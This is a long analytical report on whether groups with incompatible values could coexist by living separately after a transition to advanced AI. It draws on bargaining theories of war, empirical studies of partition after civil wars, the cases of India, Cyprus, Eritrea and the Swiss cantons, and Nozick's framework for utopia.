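# Living separately: whether groups with incompatible values could coexist peacefully after a transition to advanced technology

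## What living separately means and why it might be needed

Some groups want societies that cannot exist in the same place. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Environmentalists want above all to preserve natural ecosystems. Total utilitarians, who think an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, want to spread joy as widely as they can. On one planet these goals conflict, because land left as wilderness can't be used for homes or for the computers that might one day run happy digital minds. If people can settle space, though, the environmentalists could keep the Earth and the utilitarians could have distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want.

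Living separately is an arrangement in which groups hold distinct territory or resources, govern themselves and keep contact low. People have long tried versions of it, such as drawing new borders after civil wars or forming religious communities that keep to themselves inside larger states. Very advanced technology would make far more territory and resources available to divide, and the parties who disagree may by then include AI systems as well as people.

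### The alternatives

Separation matters only where values are incompatible, meaning that the groups' aims cannot all be largely fulfilled in one shared society. Such groups might still come to agree about what is good, and then they would have no need to separate. Or they might keep their different aims and look for a compromise within one society. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) describes one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom, which could build a common society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Where such a hybrid exists, it is better than separation because the same resources serve both groups at once, instead of being split between them.

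Often no hybrid exists. In another example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but pray to different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Claudia, who cares about the environment, could strike a better bargain with either of them than they could with each other, even though Annie and Bob seem to have more in common.

Domination, in which one group rules and the other lives by the ruling group's values, needs nobody's consent. It can happen by majority vote as well as by conquest. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and most voters care little about. War can end in domination or in a border between the sides, and it destroys part of what they were fighting over.

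Living separately is a fallback because it requires less than agreement or compromise does. Each group only has to prefer an undisturbed share of its own to a fight, without persuading the other or designing a society that both could bear. But the groups give up the chance of a shared society, along with much of what neighbours ordinarily gain from one another. Borders also sort people imperfectly, because some members of any group will come to dislike its way of life. Unless those members have an enforceable right to leave, separation can leave a group free to dominate its own dissenting members.

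### Three kinds of incompatibility

How much a border helps depends on what the groups disagree about. Many disagreements are about how one's own community should live, including its laws, its worship, how it raises children and which technologies it allows. If Annie and Bob want to worship differently, they need only two temples and enough people to fill them. Separation fully resolves their disagreement if neither minds what goes on in the other's temple.

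Other disagreements concern what resources are for. The environmentalists and the utilitarians may not object to each other's customs but still want the same valley for different purposes. A border changes their dispute from how to use resources to how to divide them, which is easier to settle when there is a lot to share and when the groups want different parts of it.

The hardest disagreements are about what other people do, wherever they do it. Someone who thinks animal suffering is terrible will find it just as terrible when it happens across a border, out of sight. This report calls such values "values about others' conduct". Events in another group's territory can frustrate them even if the groups have no contact. People who hold these values are also vulnerable to threats, because another group can commit to doing the thing they hate unless it gets a concession.

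The same two groups can fit any of these descriptions, depending on exactly what they value. Environmentalists who love the Earth's forests can let the utilitarians have the other galaxies. Environmentalists who think every untouched planet should stay untouched could not accept the division in MacAskill's example, which they would see as an enormous catastrophe.

### Saturating and linear values

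Whether dividing resources can satisfy every group depends on how much each one needs. Values are saturating if a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost fully. Suppose a community wants good lives for its members and their descendants on a few pleasant planets. If one star system fulfils 90 per cent of its aims, a second brings the total to 99 per cent and a third to 99.9 per cent, then the rest of the universe could add only the last 0.1 per cent.

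Values are linear if each added unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that humanity could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best possible future, if nothing very good happened in the other galaxies. If two groups with rival linear values split the galaxies evenly, each would get about half of the value it could have had, and each further galaxy a group gave up to the other would be as great a loss as the first.

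People who aren't utilitarians can have linear values too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as a hobby. Competitive wants are even harder to accommodate. If two rivals each want to own more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, they can't both be satisfied, however much they have. Even a ceiling on value doesn't guarantee saturation. As Forethought points out, someone who puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole will act much like someone whose values are linear, because anything humanity does moves the total only a very short way along the curve, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch.

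Many people probably hold values of both sorts. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) models this as a utility function U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x stands for goods for oneself, y for altruistic goods, and f levels off as x grows. A poor person spends almost everything on x, but a very rich person gains little from more x and so spends nearly every further unit on y. The formula works equally well if y stands for collecting galaxies like stamps. People who look easily satisfied today could therefore come to value resources linearly if they became very rich.

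### Whether superintelligent advice would end disagreement

Nobody would need the fallback of living separately if people came to agree on values, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, would bring this about. They argue that although almost everyone already values health, wealth and autonomy, these goods are useful for nearly any purpose, so agreement about them reveals little about people's purposes. For example, hedonists, who think only the quality of experience matters, favour curing diseases, and so do people who think a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied. But the two groups would disagree if they had the power to redesign minds. The hedonists might move towards something like undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other group might even see as making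 lives worse.

Pressure to conform also hides disagreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their change of mind seems real, so pressure may sometimes resolve disagreement as well as hide it. But this pressure came from a stronger neighbour, and groups that live apart with little contact would put little such pressure on each other. Separation might therefore widen the differences that made it necessary.

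A further argument is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may yet move much further apart. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot remain close together whatever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart. MacAskill adds a simple model in which each person's view wanders at random across a plane. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundredfold increase in reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. But the model leaves out any pull towards a common destination, so it is not evidence against the pull that believers in convergence think exists. A more persuasive point is that advanced technology would multiply the directions people could take. Some might stay roughly as they are, while others might enhance their bodies, or copy their minds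 into computers and then edit the copies. All of them might take advice from AI systems with different training and different characters.

The most important argument concerns idealised values, meaning what a person would value after ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Each person's idealised values would then depend on the procedure they chose for reflection. They would have to decide how much weight to give first intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, which contradictions to fix and which side of each should give way, and how far reflection may lead from their present convictions before the result no longer counts as their own. Logic does not settle these choices. Even two people who arrived at classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences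 is best and which physical structures produce it with the fewest resources. A small difference there could leave each regarding the other's ideal future as mostly waste.

There is also a good case that moral disagreement would shrink, and the two authors set out much of it themselves. A lot of moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Superintelligent advisers should be good at clearing up both. They could also run billions of simulated reflections for each person, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. *Bounded Morality* (2026) supports this case with a formal account of moral reasoning under limited resources, in which people with identical values disagree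 because one considers more of the affected parties and another traces the consequences further. More capacity would shrink such differences. And if moral truths exist in the way that mathematical truths do, it should matter little whether a human or an AI discovers them, just as it matters little which of them proves a theorem. *Against Coercion* (2026) infers that humans and AI would then have a decent chance of agreeing, but might not, since what the truths are and how anyone finds them would remain open questions.

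Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that removing mistakes is not enough to produce agreement if people start from different views and trust different procedures. They also doubt that most people want advice that questions their values. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is fundamentally wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that endless reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers instead, but still buy the present. Even if there are moral facts, people may not be motivated to learn or follow them. The true morality might look alien to almost everyone. If believing it automatically moved people to act, many would prefer not to learn it, and if it didn't, they could believe it and carry on as before.

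One might hope that reflective people would at least want others to get what they want. *Convergence and Compromise* compares this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever. That comparison seems too quick, because a wish to leave other people content may last longer than a particular friendship. Peaceful separation would depend on this kind of wish.

AI systems with their own moral views would add another party to moral disagreements. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) predicts an "inevitable and ultimate moral divergence" between human ethics and that of superintelligent systems, mostly on the grounds that such systems would reason about morality better than people can. This does not fully support the conclusion, because people may catch up by listening to the better reasoner. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it less plausible that humans would agree with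 one another while AIs and aliens did not. In their view, either something about the world leads very different minds to agree, or there is little to make even humans agree.

This argument gives reason to doubt that people's values will converge closely enough to secure more than half of all the value the future could hold. Neighbours can share a town with much less agreement than that. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect lasting disagreement over what very large resources should be used for, but much less reason to expect that people will find one another's company unbearable.

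### Why groups fight over what they could split

Lasting disagreement need not lead to fighting, since the parties could divide what they disagree about. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to do this. Suppose two parties can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is worth $30 to each on average, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each party more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

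Let the whole prize count as 1, let p be the probability that party A wins a war against party B, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the damage war does to each. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Such a share always exists if war harms either side, provided that neither likes gambling with its survival and the prize can be divided finely enough.

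The lack of a common authority, a body above the separate groups that stops attacks and enforces the shared rules, is therefore not enough to explain war. It explains why nothing prevents a war but not why both sides pass up a deal that would spare them the losses of fighting. Fearon makes the same objection to explanations based on the security dilemma, in which one group's steps to protect itself make another less safe, when they don't show why bargaining could not resolve it. He sets aside irrational leaders and leaders whose wars harm others but not themselves, though he considers both important, and looks for reasons why even rational parties would fight.

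Private information is one reason the two sides can fail to reach a peaceful settlement. If both feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. They could share what they know, but each gains by appearing stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can take the other's word. A side that reveals how it would win may also no longer be able to win.

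Parties who know everything about each other can still go to war because they can't commit to peace. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. Something similar happens when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose whichever side strikes first wins three times in four, and each side's losses from war equal a fifth of the prize's value. Each side can then expect a net 55 per cent of the prize by striking first, so neither will keep to a deal that gives it less. No division can give both sides that much, so none will hold, even though both would prefer some divisions to war.

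Shifts in power have the same effect over a longer time. A group that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now, even if it doesn't expect an invasion later, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in a future peace. The rival would promise restraint to avoid the attack, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to states racing to build advanced AI and finds that such commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

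Borders themselves can cause such shifts. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared, among other things, that he would use them to press for more, and a war followed that both governments had wished to avoid. This is a problem for plans of separation, because where a border runs can matter as much as how much lies on either side of it.

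Fearon's remaining answer is that some goods may be indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He found this the weakest of the three, because parties can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. A lottery for the throne would do less damage than a war, but the loser may refuse to accept the result.

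Values about others' conduct can make a divisible prize as hard to share peacefully as an indivisible one. Suppose, in the $100 example, that each party suffers a loss worth $100 if the other has any money to spend on what the first abhors. An even split is then worth −$50 to each. War is worth −$20, since it offers an even chance of ending the abhorrent practice for good. No split gives both sides as much as war does. If the loss is instead $1 for every dollar the other has, an even split is worth zero, which is better than war. The prospects for peace therefore depend heavily on whether people object to how much of something others do or to their doing it at all.

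The university lecture notes *The Causes of War* list the costs of peace alongside Fearon's three causes of war. Guards and weapons cost money every year, so a long enough armed peace can come to look more expensive than one decisive war.

Four questions apply to any separation. First, does each group get enough resources by its own measure? Enough may be very little for a group with saturating values, and may have no upper limit for a group with linear ones. Second, is contact between the groups low enough, and does low contact even help, given what each group minds about the other? Third, would the peace last after one side had grown much stronger? It might last because a common authority enforced it, or because the agreement was self-enforcing, so that no party could break it later or had any reason to. Fourth, are the shares fair, both between the groups and to the people inside them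 who never chose their group?

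## What partitions after civil wars and the Swiss cantons show

Governments and armies have often drawn new borders between groups that had just fought each other, and political scientists have counted how often the fighting resumed. These cases are the closest thing we have to a test of whether a border can keep the peace between hostile neighbours. Most of this research starts from a theory of why groups may attack each other even when they only want to be safe.

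### The security dilemma between groups

Scholars had long applied the idea of the security dilemma to states. A state with no authority above it arms to protect itself. Its neighbours can't tell whether it plans to defend itself or to attack, so they arm too, and the first state ends up less safe than before. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, written as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up, Posen (1993) argued that ethnic groups face the same dilemma when the state that used to police them collapses.

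The security dilemma is most severe when defensive strength looks the same as offensive strength. Newly independent groups seldom have sophisticated weapons, so their power comes mainly from how many people they can mobilise and how united those people feel. The solidarity that helps a group hold its own towns would also help it take someone else's. Because a group's strength doesn't reveal its intentions, each side looks at what the other did the last time nobody restrained it. The old regime usually suppressed or twisted that history, families passed it down by word of mouth, and politicians competing for followers retell it in its most alarming form. Each side then assumes the worst and strengthens its own solidarity, which the other takes as further evidence of danger.

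Posen's second condition is that attacking works better than defending. This is likely where one group lives in "islands" surrounded by another. An island may be too small and exposed to survive a siege, so the rest of the group may decide that only a quick offensive can save it. A small band with machine guns and mortars can also drive the civilians out of a town, and the leaders on its side can deny having sent it. A group that is ahead in building its army but expects its neighbour to catch up has another reason to strike now. Posen thought that even peacekeepers could reward attackers, because the United Nations usually negotiates a ceasefire that protects whatever the winning side has taken.

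Posen did not think that mixed settlement always leads to war. A large enclave may be able to defend itself, and a small one may be safe if its kin have a powerful state nearby that would punish an attack. Nuclear weapons would make a group's solidarity matter less, since determined infantry can't destroy the other side's missiles. Rosato (2026) gives less weight to the balance between offence and defence, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always caught in the dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If that also holds for smaller groups, a border that favours defenders would reassure them less than Posen's account suggests.

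### The case for moving people apart

Chaim Kaufmann drew the practical conclusion in two articles. In the first, from 1996, he argued that once an ethnic war has begun nobody can choose a side, because each side treats every member of the other as a combatant. Atrocities then harden these identities. In his view, power-sharing, rebuilding the state and encouraging people to see themselves differently all leave the groups living in the same towns, so each still has a reason to strike first. He thought the groups would stop fearing each other only when they lived in separate areas that they could defend. At this stage he did not think these areas had to become sovereign states, because what mattered was where people lived.

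Separation includes moving people who do not want to move. *When All Else Fails* (Kaufmann 1998) recommends it only when massive violence is otherwise all but certain and separation is the lesser evil.

Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that the ethnic security dilemma is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. Any minority that depends on the majority's state for protection has this problem, whether or not the groups are ethnic. Killers in most civil wars identify victims through local knowledge of who supports whom, rather than by their looks, and that knowledge exists in ideological wars too. So if separation works after ethnic wars, it should work after others too. They note that the partition of China and Taiwan, which followed a non-ethnic war, has done fairly well, though the two sides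 clashed in the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s. Leaders may also want their neighbour's land as well as safety, and a border that makes people safer does not stop leaders from wanting land.

### Counting partitions

*Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (Sambanis, 2000) was the first large test of whether partition keeps the peace, and its raw counts show no advantage for partition. It covers 125 civil wars fought since 1944, each with more than 1,000 deaths. Of these, 21 led to partition, which Sambanis defined as a changed border together with a movement of people. Peace failed within two years in 5 of the 21 partitions (24 per cent) and in 27 of the 104 other cases (26 per cent). After five years the rates were 26 per cent for partitions and 25 per cent for the other cases. Eight of the 27 failures were wars that had never stopped, and excluding them lowers the two-year rate for undivided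 countries to 20 per cent.

Plain counts can mislead because partitions tended to follow the bloodiest wars. A drug given only to the sickest patients may likewise look useless even if it works. Sambanis therefore estimated the effect of partition while holding constant the deaths and displacement in the war, how it ended, how long it lasted, the size of the government's army, income and the ethnic mix. In his estimates, partition lowered the chance of two peaceful years by 2.7 percentage points after ethnic wars and raised it by 8.8 points across all wars, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. For ethnic wars, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 37 points to a rise of 30. The result is a good reason not to rely on partition, but it can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Ending an ethnic war with a treaty instead of an informal truce raised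 the chance of peace by about 12 points, a statistically significant effect.

In *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (2007), Chapman and Roeder argued that earlier researchers had grouped together arrangements that work differently. A region can become a sovereign state, break away without recognition (as Abkhazia did from Georgia), gain autonomy inside the old state, or return to central rule. They expected only full independence to bring lasting peace. The new state and the rest of the old one make few decisions jointly, so they have less to quarrel over. The old state's leaders also gradually stop regarding the lost territory as theirs, as most Russian politicians seemed to do with Crimea and other areas in the 1990s, though Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Chapman and Roeder thought autonomy was worse than either independence or central rule, because it gives separatist leaders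 schools, offices and money they can use to strengthen a separate identity, while the central government goes on claiming the region.

They tested this on 72 ethnic civil wars, seven of which had produced new states: Pakistan, Israel, Bangladesh, Namibia, Eritrea, Croatia and Bosnia. They counted an outcome as a success if the parties did not escalate their conflict again for at least two years. Of the seven partitions, only that of Palestine failed. Full partition was the only arrangement that did better than central rule by a statistically significant margin.

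There are only seven partitions and one failure, so reclassifying a single case can change the result. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reproduced the result exactly and then changed one thing at a time. In the table, a positive estimate means partition was associated with more lasting peace. Researchers usually call an estimate significant if its z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) is above about 2.

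| Version of the test | Wars | Estimate for partition | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Roeder's original | 72 | 2.43 | 2.73 |
| Counting only a return to civil war as failure | 72 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Only wars over self-determination | 39 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Croatia reclassified | 72 | 1.37 | 2.05 |

The 39 wars are those in which an ethnic group that saw itself as a nation fought for secession or more self-rule. Chapman and Roeder's theory concerns such wars, but their 72 cases also included wars like Algeria's in the 1990s, in which nobody sought a new state. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl checked the 39-war estimate by repeatedly resampling the data and found a plausible range of −3.16 to 7.74.

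Croatia seceded from Yugoslavia in 1991 and won the war that followed. The Serbs of its Krajina region then fought to secede from Croatia and had lost by 1995. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl read this as a partition in 1991 that failed to bring peace. Chapman and Roeder had recorded no partition in 1991 and a successful one in 1995, so they counted the second war against keeping Yugoslavia whole and the later peace in favour of a partition that didn't happen that year. Correcting this one case cut the estimated effect of partition on peace by 44 per cent, though it stayed positive and just about significant. The corrections therefore show that Chapman and Roeder's seven cases can't support their conclusion, but not that independence is useless.

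Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then made new estimates from their own list of 145 civil wars that began and ended between 1945 and 1999. They put twelve partitions on a strict list and ten more doubtful ones on a lenient list. They counted a partition as a failure if the two successor states fought each other, or if a war drew in new groups soon after the first had ended. That standard is harsher than Kaufmann's, but it seems right for anyone who has to live in those countries. For the 127 wars with enough data, the estimated effect of partition was −0.83 with the strict list (standard error 1.13) and 0.28 with the lenient list (standard error 0.97). For the 80 ethnic wars alone, the estimates were −1.05 and 1.24, again smaller than their standard errors. Even the direction of the effect depended on which partitions they included. The only sign of a benefit was less low-level violence after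 partition in ethnic wars on the lenient list, and that result was unstable.

Other things predicted peace much better. Countries were less likely to return to war if they were richer before it and grew faster afterwards, and more likely if they depended on exporting raw materials. The two researchers also paired each partition with the most similar war that had not led to one. On the strict list, peace lasted 33 percentage points less often after partition than in the paired cases (p = 0.07). Many of the pairs were not very similar, though, so this is weak evidence that partition does harm. The researchers say that neither they nor anyone before them has identified the causal effect of partition, because whatever leads to a partition may also affect whether war returns. Only 4 of the 49 secessionist wars in their data resumed within two years, whatever the settlement, so the data could show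 little benefit from partition even if it worked very well.

Supporters of partition reply that these averages mix complete separations with incomplete ones. Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, built an index of how completely each partition between 1945 and 2004 had separated the groups. Where separation was complete, neither war nor low-level violence returned for at least five years. Johnson reports that these cases did better than both incomplete partitions and other outcomes of ethnic war. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that the study compares complete partitions only with incomplete ones and assumes that they also do better than other outcomes.

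Johnson claims less in his later work. His dissertation, *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, traced migration and violence through the 1992–93 war between Georgia and Abkhazia and found that concentrating each group in its own area did not end the fighting. He argued that violence returns after partition where a weak new state contains a minority whose homeland state lies across the border. In *Partition and Peace in Civil Wars* (2022), he still argues that separating both civilians and armies makes a second war less likely. But he also argues that state collapse drives these wars more than hatred between groups does, and that displaced minorities can return peacefully once a minimal state is working. If they can, separation may be needed only until somebody restores order.

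### India, Cyprus and Eritrea

Separating mixed populations caused the most death and displacement in India. When Britain divided the country in 1947, about 15 million Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims left their homes for the side of the new border where their own religion was in the majority. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to 2 million. Advocates of partition can argue that the violence showed how badly the groups needed separating, while critics can argue that drawing the border set it off. Sambanis admits that his data can't settle whether the violence or the partition came first in India or in Cyprus.

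The partition of India also failed to bring a secure peace, despite the suffering it caused. India and Pakistan fought three wars in the following decades, still dispute Kashmir, and exchanged air and missile strikes as recently as May 2025. Refugees spread the conflict to Tripura and Assam, in India's north-east, where the arrival of Bengalis upset the balance between local groups and led to insurgencies. Pakistan itself split in 1971, when its eastern half became Bangladesh after another bloody war. Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought since, but India lies between them, so they could hardly reach each other.

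New borders also seldom produce the uniform populations that Kaufmann's argument depends on. By one common index, the chance that two people picked at random in a country belong to different ethnic groups is only 0.22 in Bangladesh, but it is 0.76 in Ethiopia and 0.65 in Eritrea, which seceded from Ethiopia. People who agreed about independence can also divide over something else, as the Irish did when they fought a civil war in 1922–23 over the treaty that had given them self-government.

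The line dividing Cyprus has held for half a century, though the reason is still disputed. Greek and Turkish Cypriots shared power under the 1960 constitution until fighting broke out in 1963. More than 30 per cent of the Turkish Cypriots then moved into enclaves that they ran and defended themselves. An almost textbook security dilemma followed. During six months of 1967 the Greek Cypriot National Guard built 52 new fortified positions and the Turkish Cypriots built 130, while the United Nations complained that the defences kept tension high. In 1974 officers from Greece staged a coup, Turkey invaded, and the island split in two. About 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled south and more than 40,000 Turkish Cypriots went north.

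Johnson takes the enclaves as proof that separation works when it is complete but not when it is partial. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl note that the two communities hardly fought from 1968 to 1974, although they still lived interspersed. The violence of those years was among Greek Cypriots. Turkey's threat to invade had protected the Turkish minority, as Posen's theory allows, and a coup organised from outside ended the calm. Their reading seems the better one, because it also explains the peace since 1974. Turkey's army is far larger than the Cypriot National Guard, and NATO has had strong reasons to keep two of its members from fighting. In 1997 the Greek Cypriot government tried to acquire Russian anti-aircraft missiles, but Turkish pressure defeated the plan. The border depends on an outside army, and it would become less secure if that army's commitment weakened.

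Eritrea is the hardest case for Kaufmann's theory. It became independent in 1993 with Ethiopia's consent, two years after Eritrean and Ethiopian rebels had defeated the old regime. The two populations had separated completely, so neither side had enclaves of its own people to rescue. Despite full independence and complete separation, the two countries fought a war from 1998 to 2000 over the exact location of their border, in which tens of thousands of people died. They came close to another war in 2005.

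The Eritrean case also shows a weakness in the measurements. The civil war ended in 1991 and the border war began in 1998, so a researcher who checks for peace after two or even five years records a success. Sambanis's first data set uses a two-year cutoff and therefore counts Eritrea as a peaceful partition.

A partition can also make war more likely in countries that had no part in it. Fearon argued in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004) that if great powers support new states once violence passes some level, separatists elsewhere learn to use violence. Kosovo's Albanians, for example, might not have rebelled against Serbia if they had not seen other countries accept the secession of Croatia and Bosnia. The evidence for such imitation across borders is thin. Kaufmann had argued in 1998, in reply to earlier critics with the same worry, that civil war is too destructive for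 people to start one because of an example elsewhere. Fearon's argument still matters for any general rule of separation, because other groups will try to use the rule later.

### Separations without a war

All of these studies leave out countries that split peacefully, such as Czechoslovakia in 1993, and Malaysia and Singapore in 1965. Sambanis reasonably excluded them because he was asking whether war returns, and it can't return where it never happened. But because the studies only compare ways of ending wars that have already killed thousands of people, we can't infer from them whether dividing a country beforehand would have prevented a war.

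Adding the peaceful cases would not show that separation works better than the statistics suggest, because Czechs and Slovaks would very probably have stayed at peace in one country. Groups that can negotiate a separation are the ones that least need it for their safety. A proper test would take countries at similar risk of civil war and compare how many went to war among those that divided early and those that did not. Sambanis sketched such a study but did not carry it out. Until somebody does, the peaceful cases show only that a border can be drawn without hostility and expulsion. This matters because a planned separation between groups that had never fought would resemble Czechoslovakia's more than Yugoslavia's.

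### Patch size and the Swiss cantons

In *Global Pattern Formation and Ethnic/Cultural Violence* (2007), May Lim, Richard Metzler and Yaneer Bar-Yam simulated people who move to live near others of their own group. Over time, small patches of each group merge into larger ones. Lim and colleagues proposed that violence depends on the size of these patches. In a thoroughly mixed area, no group is big enough to treat public places as its own. In a very large patch, most people rarely meet anyone from another group. Violence is likely at sizes in between, where a patch is big enough for its members to impose their customs on public places but small enough that outsiders keep coming through and breaking them.

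They ran a mathematical filter over census maps to find such patches. A simplified version takes a group's share of the population inside a circle of the critical size and subtracts its share in the ring around the circle. A district that is 90 per cent Serb, surrounded by a ring that is 10 per cent Serb, scores 0.8. A well-mixed region and a place deep inside a large uniform territory both score close to zero, because the circle and the ring have the same mix. The model predicts violence in the places with high scores. In the former Yugoslavia and India, these places closely matched the locations of reported fighting.

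This model implies two opposite remedies. People can separate further, behind clear boundaries, or they can mix more thoroughly until no patch reaches the dangerous size. Sambanis had similarly suggested, at the end of his study of partition, that if borders are to change after a civil war, it might be better to combine large groups than to divide them.

A model that predicts where violence occurs should also be right about places that stay peaceful. *Good Fences* (2014), by Alex Rutherford and colleagues, therefore applies the model to Switzerland, which has four national languages and was divided for centuries between Catholics and Protestants. The paper adds borders to the calculation, so that people across a mountain range, a lake or a political boundary no longer count as part of a place's surroundings. A patch with a border around it then no longer counts as an island, and its score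 falls.

The Alps and the lakes separate many of the language groups in this way. Boundaries between cantons, the largely self-governing units of the Swiss federation, often separate the religious groups, as do boundaries between smaller districts in some places. Where no such boundary existed, the groups were mostly far enough apart or mixed enough for the model to predict peace. The exception was the north-west of the canton of Bern, where the model predicted trouble because the Jura mountains are too easy to cross to keep French and German speakers apart.

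Modern Switzerland had its violent separatist conflict in Jura, where French-speaking militants carried out arson and bomb attacks in the 1960s. In a series of votes in the 1970s, the region as a whole first chose to form its own canton, then its southern districts chose to stay with Bern, and then communes along the new line could choose which side to join. The canton of Jura was created in 1979. Rutherford and colleagues found that political boundaries in the former Yugoslavia, unlike those in most of Switzerland, mostly did not follow the boundaries between groups. The areas where they did follow them stayed peaceful.

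The fit is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The Swiss test rests on one correctly predicted conflict, which was small by the standards of the civil wars above. Researchers also can't derive the size of a dangerous patch from the theory, and have to estimate it from places where people have already fought. Nor does the model explain when violence starts. Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims lived in much the same pattern in 1975 as in 1991, but only in 1991 was the Yugoslav state falling apart. Posen's account explains the timing better, since it begins with the collapse of the authority that had kept the groups safe.

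Another difficulty is that *Good Fences* does not separate the effect of Swiss borders from the effects of other things that may have kept the peace. The mountains and most of the cantonal borders were already there in 1847, when seven Catholic cantons that had formed their own alliance fought a short civil war against the rest. Catholic and Protestant cantons had fought several times before that. The long peace dates from the federal constitution of 1848, which put a common government above the cantons. Prosperity and frequent referendums may also have helped, as may the fact that language and religion divide the Swiss along different lines, so that opponents on one question are often allies on another.

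The southern districts of Jura also show that people who share a language may not want to share a canton. They spoke French, like the north, but were mainly Protestant, like most of Bern, and they chose Bern. People do not always identify with the group a census-taker would assign them to. Some also change their minds, as the town of Moutier did when it voted in 2021 to leave Bern for Jura.

### Which lessons carry over

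Groups that separate after a transition to advanced technology could avoid the worst of this history if they settle empty territory. The expulsions of 1947 and 1974 happened because people already lived among one another on land they could not replace. Settlers of new land have no isolated pockets of their own people to rescue and nobody to drive out, and each can choose where to go. But if the groups divide places where they already live side by side, they would again have the reasons to strike first that Posen describes, and they would have to decide who moves.

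Other groups could easily repeat Eritrea's mistake of leaving a border unsettled. Two groups can go to war over an unsettled border even if they don't disagree about how to live and neither has members on the other's side. To avoid this, they would need to agree on the border, and on who settles disputes about it, before the land on either side becomes valuable or one group becomes much stronger.

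The peace in Cyprus is harder to reproduce. Turkey and NATO were outside the island and far stronger than anyone on it. If a few groups divided everything anyone can reach among themselves, no outsider would be left to deter an attack, and the groups would have to create a guarantor or do without one.

The wars in these studies were also mostly about who would govern a territory and whether a minority would be safe there, and a border can settle both questions. None of the studies examines groups that are safe and self-governing but can't bear what their neighbours do at home, so the record provides almost no evidence about values that concern other people's conduct.

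Switzerland is the most encouraging of these examples, but its groups are also the least separate. The Swiss trade, travel and move across cantonal borders, and they elect a common parliament. Their cantons are evidence for putting borders between groups within a shared state, and much weaker evidence for separating groups completely. Even the redrawing of Bern's border depended on the shared state, because a border can be moved by vote only if both sides trust a higher authority to run the vote and enforce the result.

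## Self-governing communities under a common authority: Nozick, the Archipelago and the Amish

The Swiss cantons run most of their own affairs under a state that keeps the peace between them. Several writers have proposed a society organized in a similar way, with many more kinds of community and far fewer common laws. People would choose a community and could later move to another. The communities would live separately but would not be sovereign, since a common authority would stop them from attacking one another.

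### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known proposal of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The earlier parts argue from individual rights for a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts but does little else. In the last part he tried to reach the same conclusion without relying on rights, by asking what the best possible society would be.

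Nozick imagined that you could create any world you liked, including its inhabitants, and go to live in it. The inhabitants would have the same power, so any who preferred another world could create it and leave. Nozick called a world stable if nobody in it could imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. A world with its creator as emperor would not be stable, because the subjects would leave for a similar world without the emperor. As the philosopher Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, you couldn't stipulate that everyone in your world would love it, because then any world would count as stable.

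In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds, and Nozick admitted that they are a poor substitute. People cannot create the neighbours they would like, and communities interfere with each other. Finding out about other places and moving there takes time and money, and some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them leaving.

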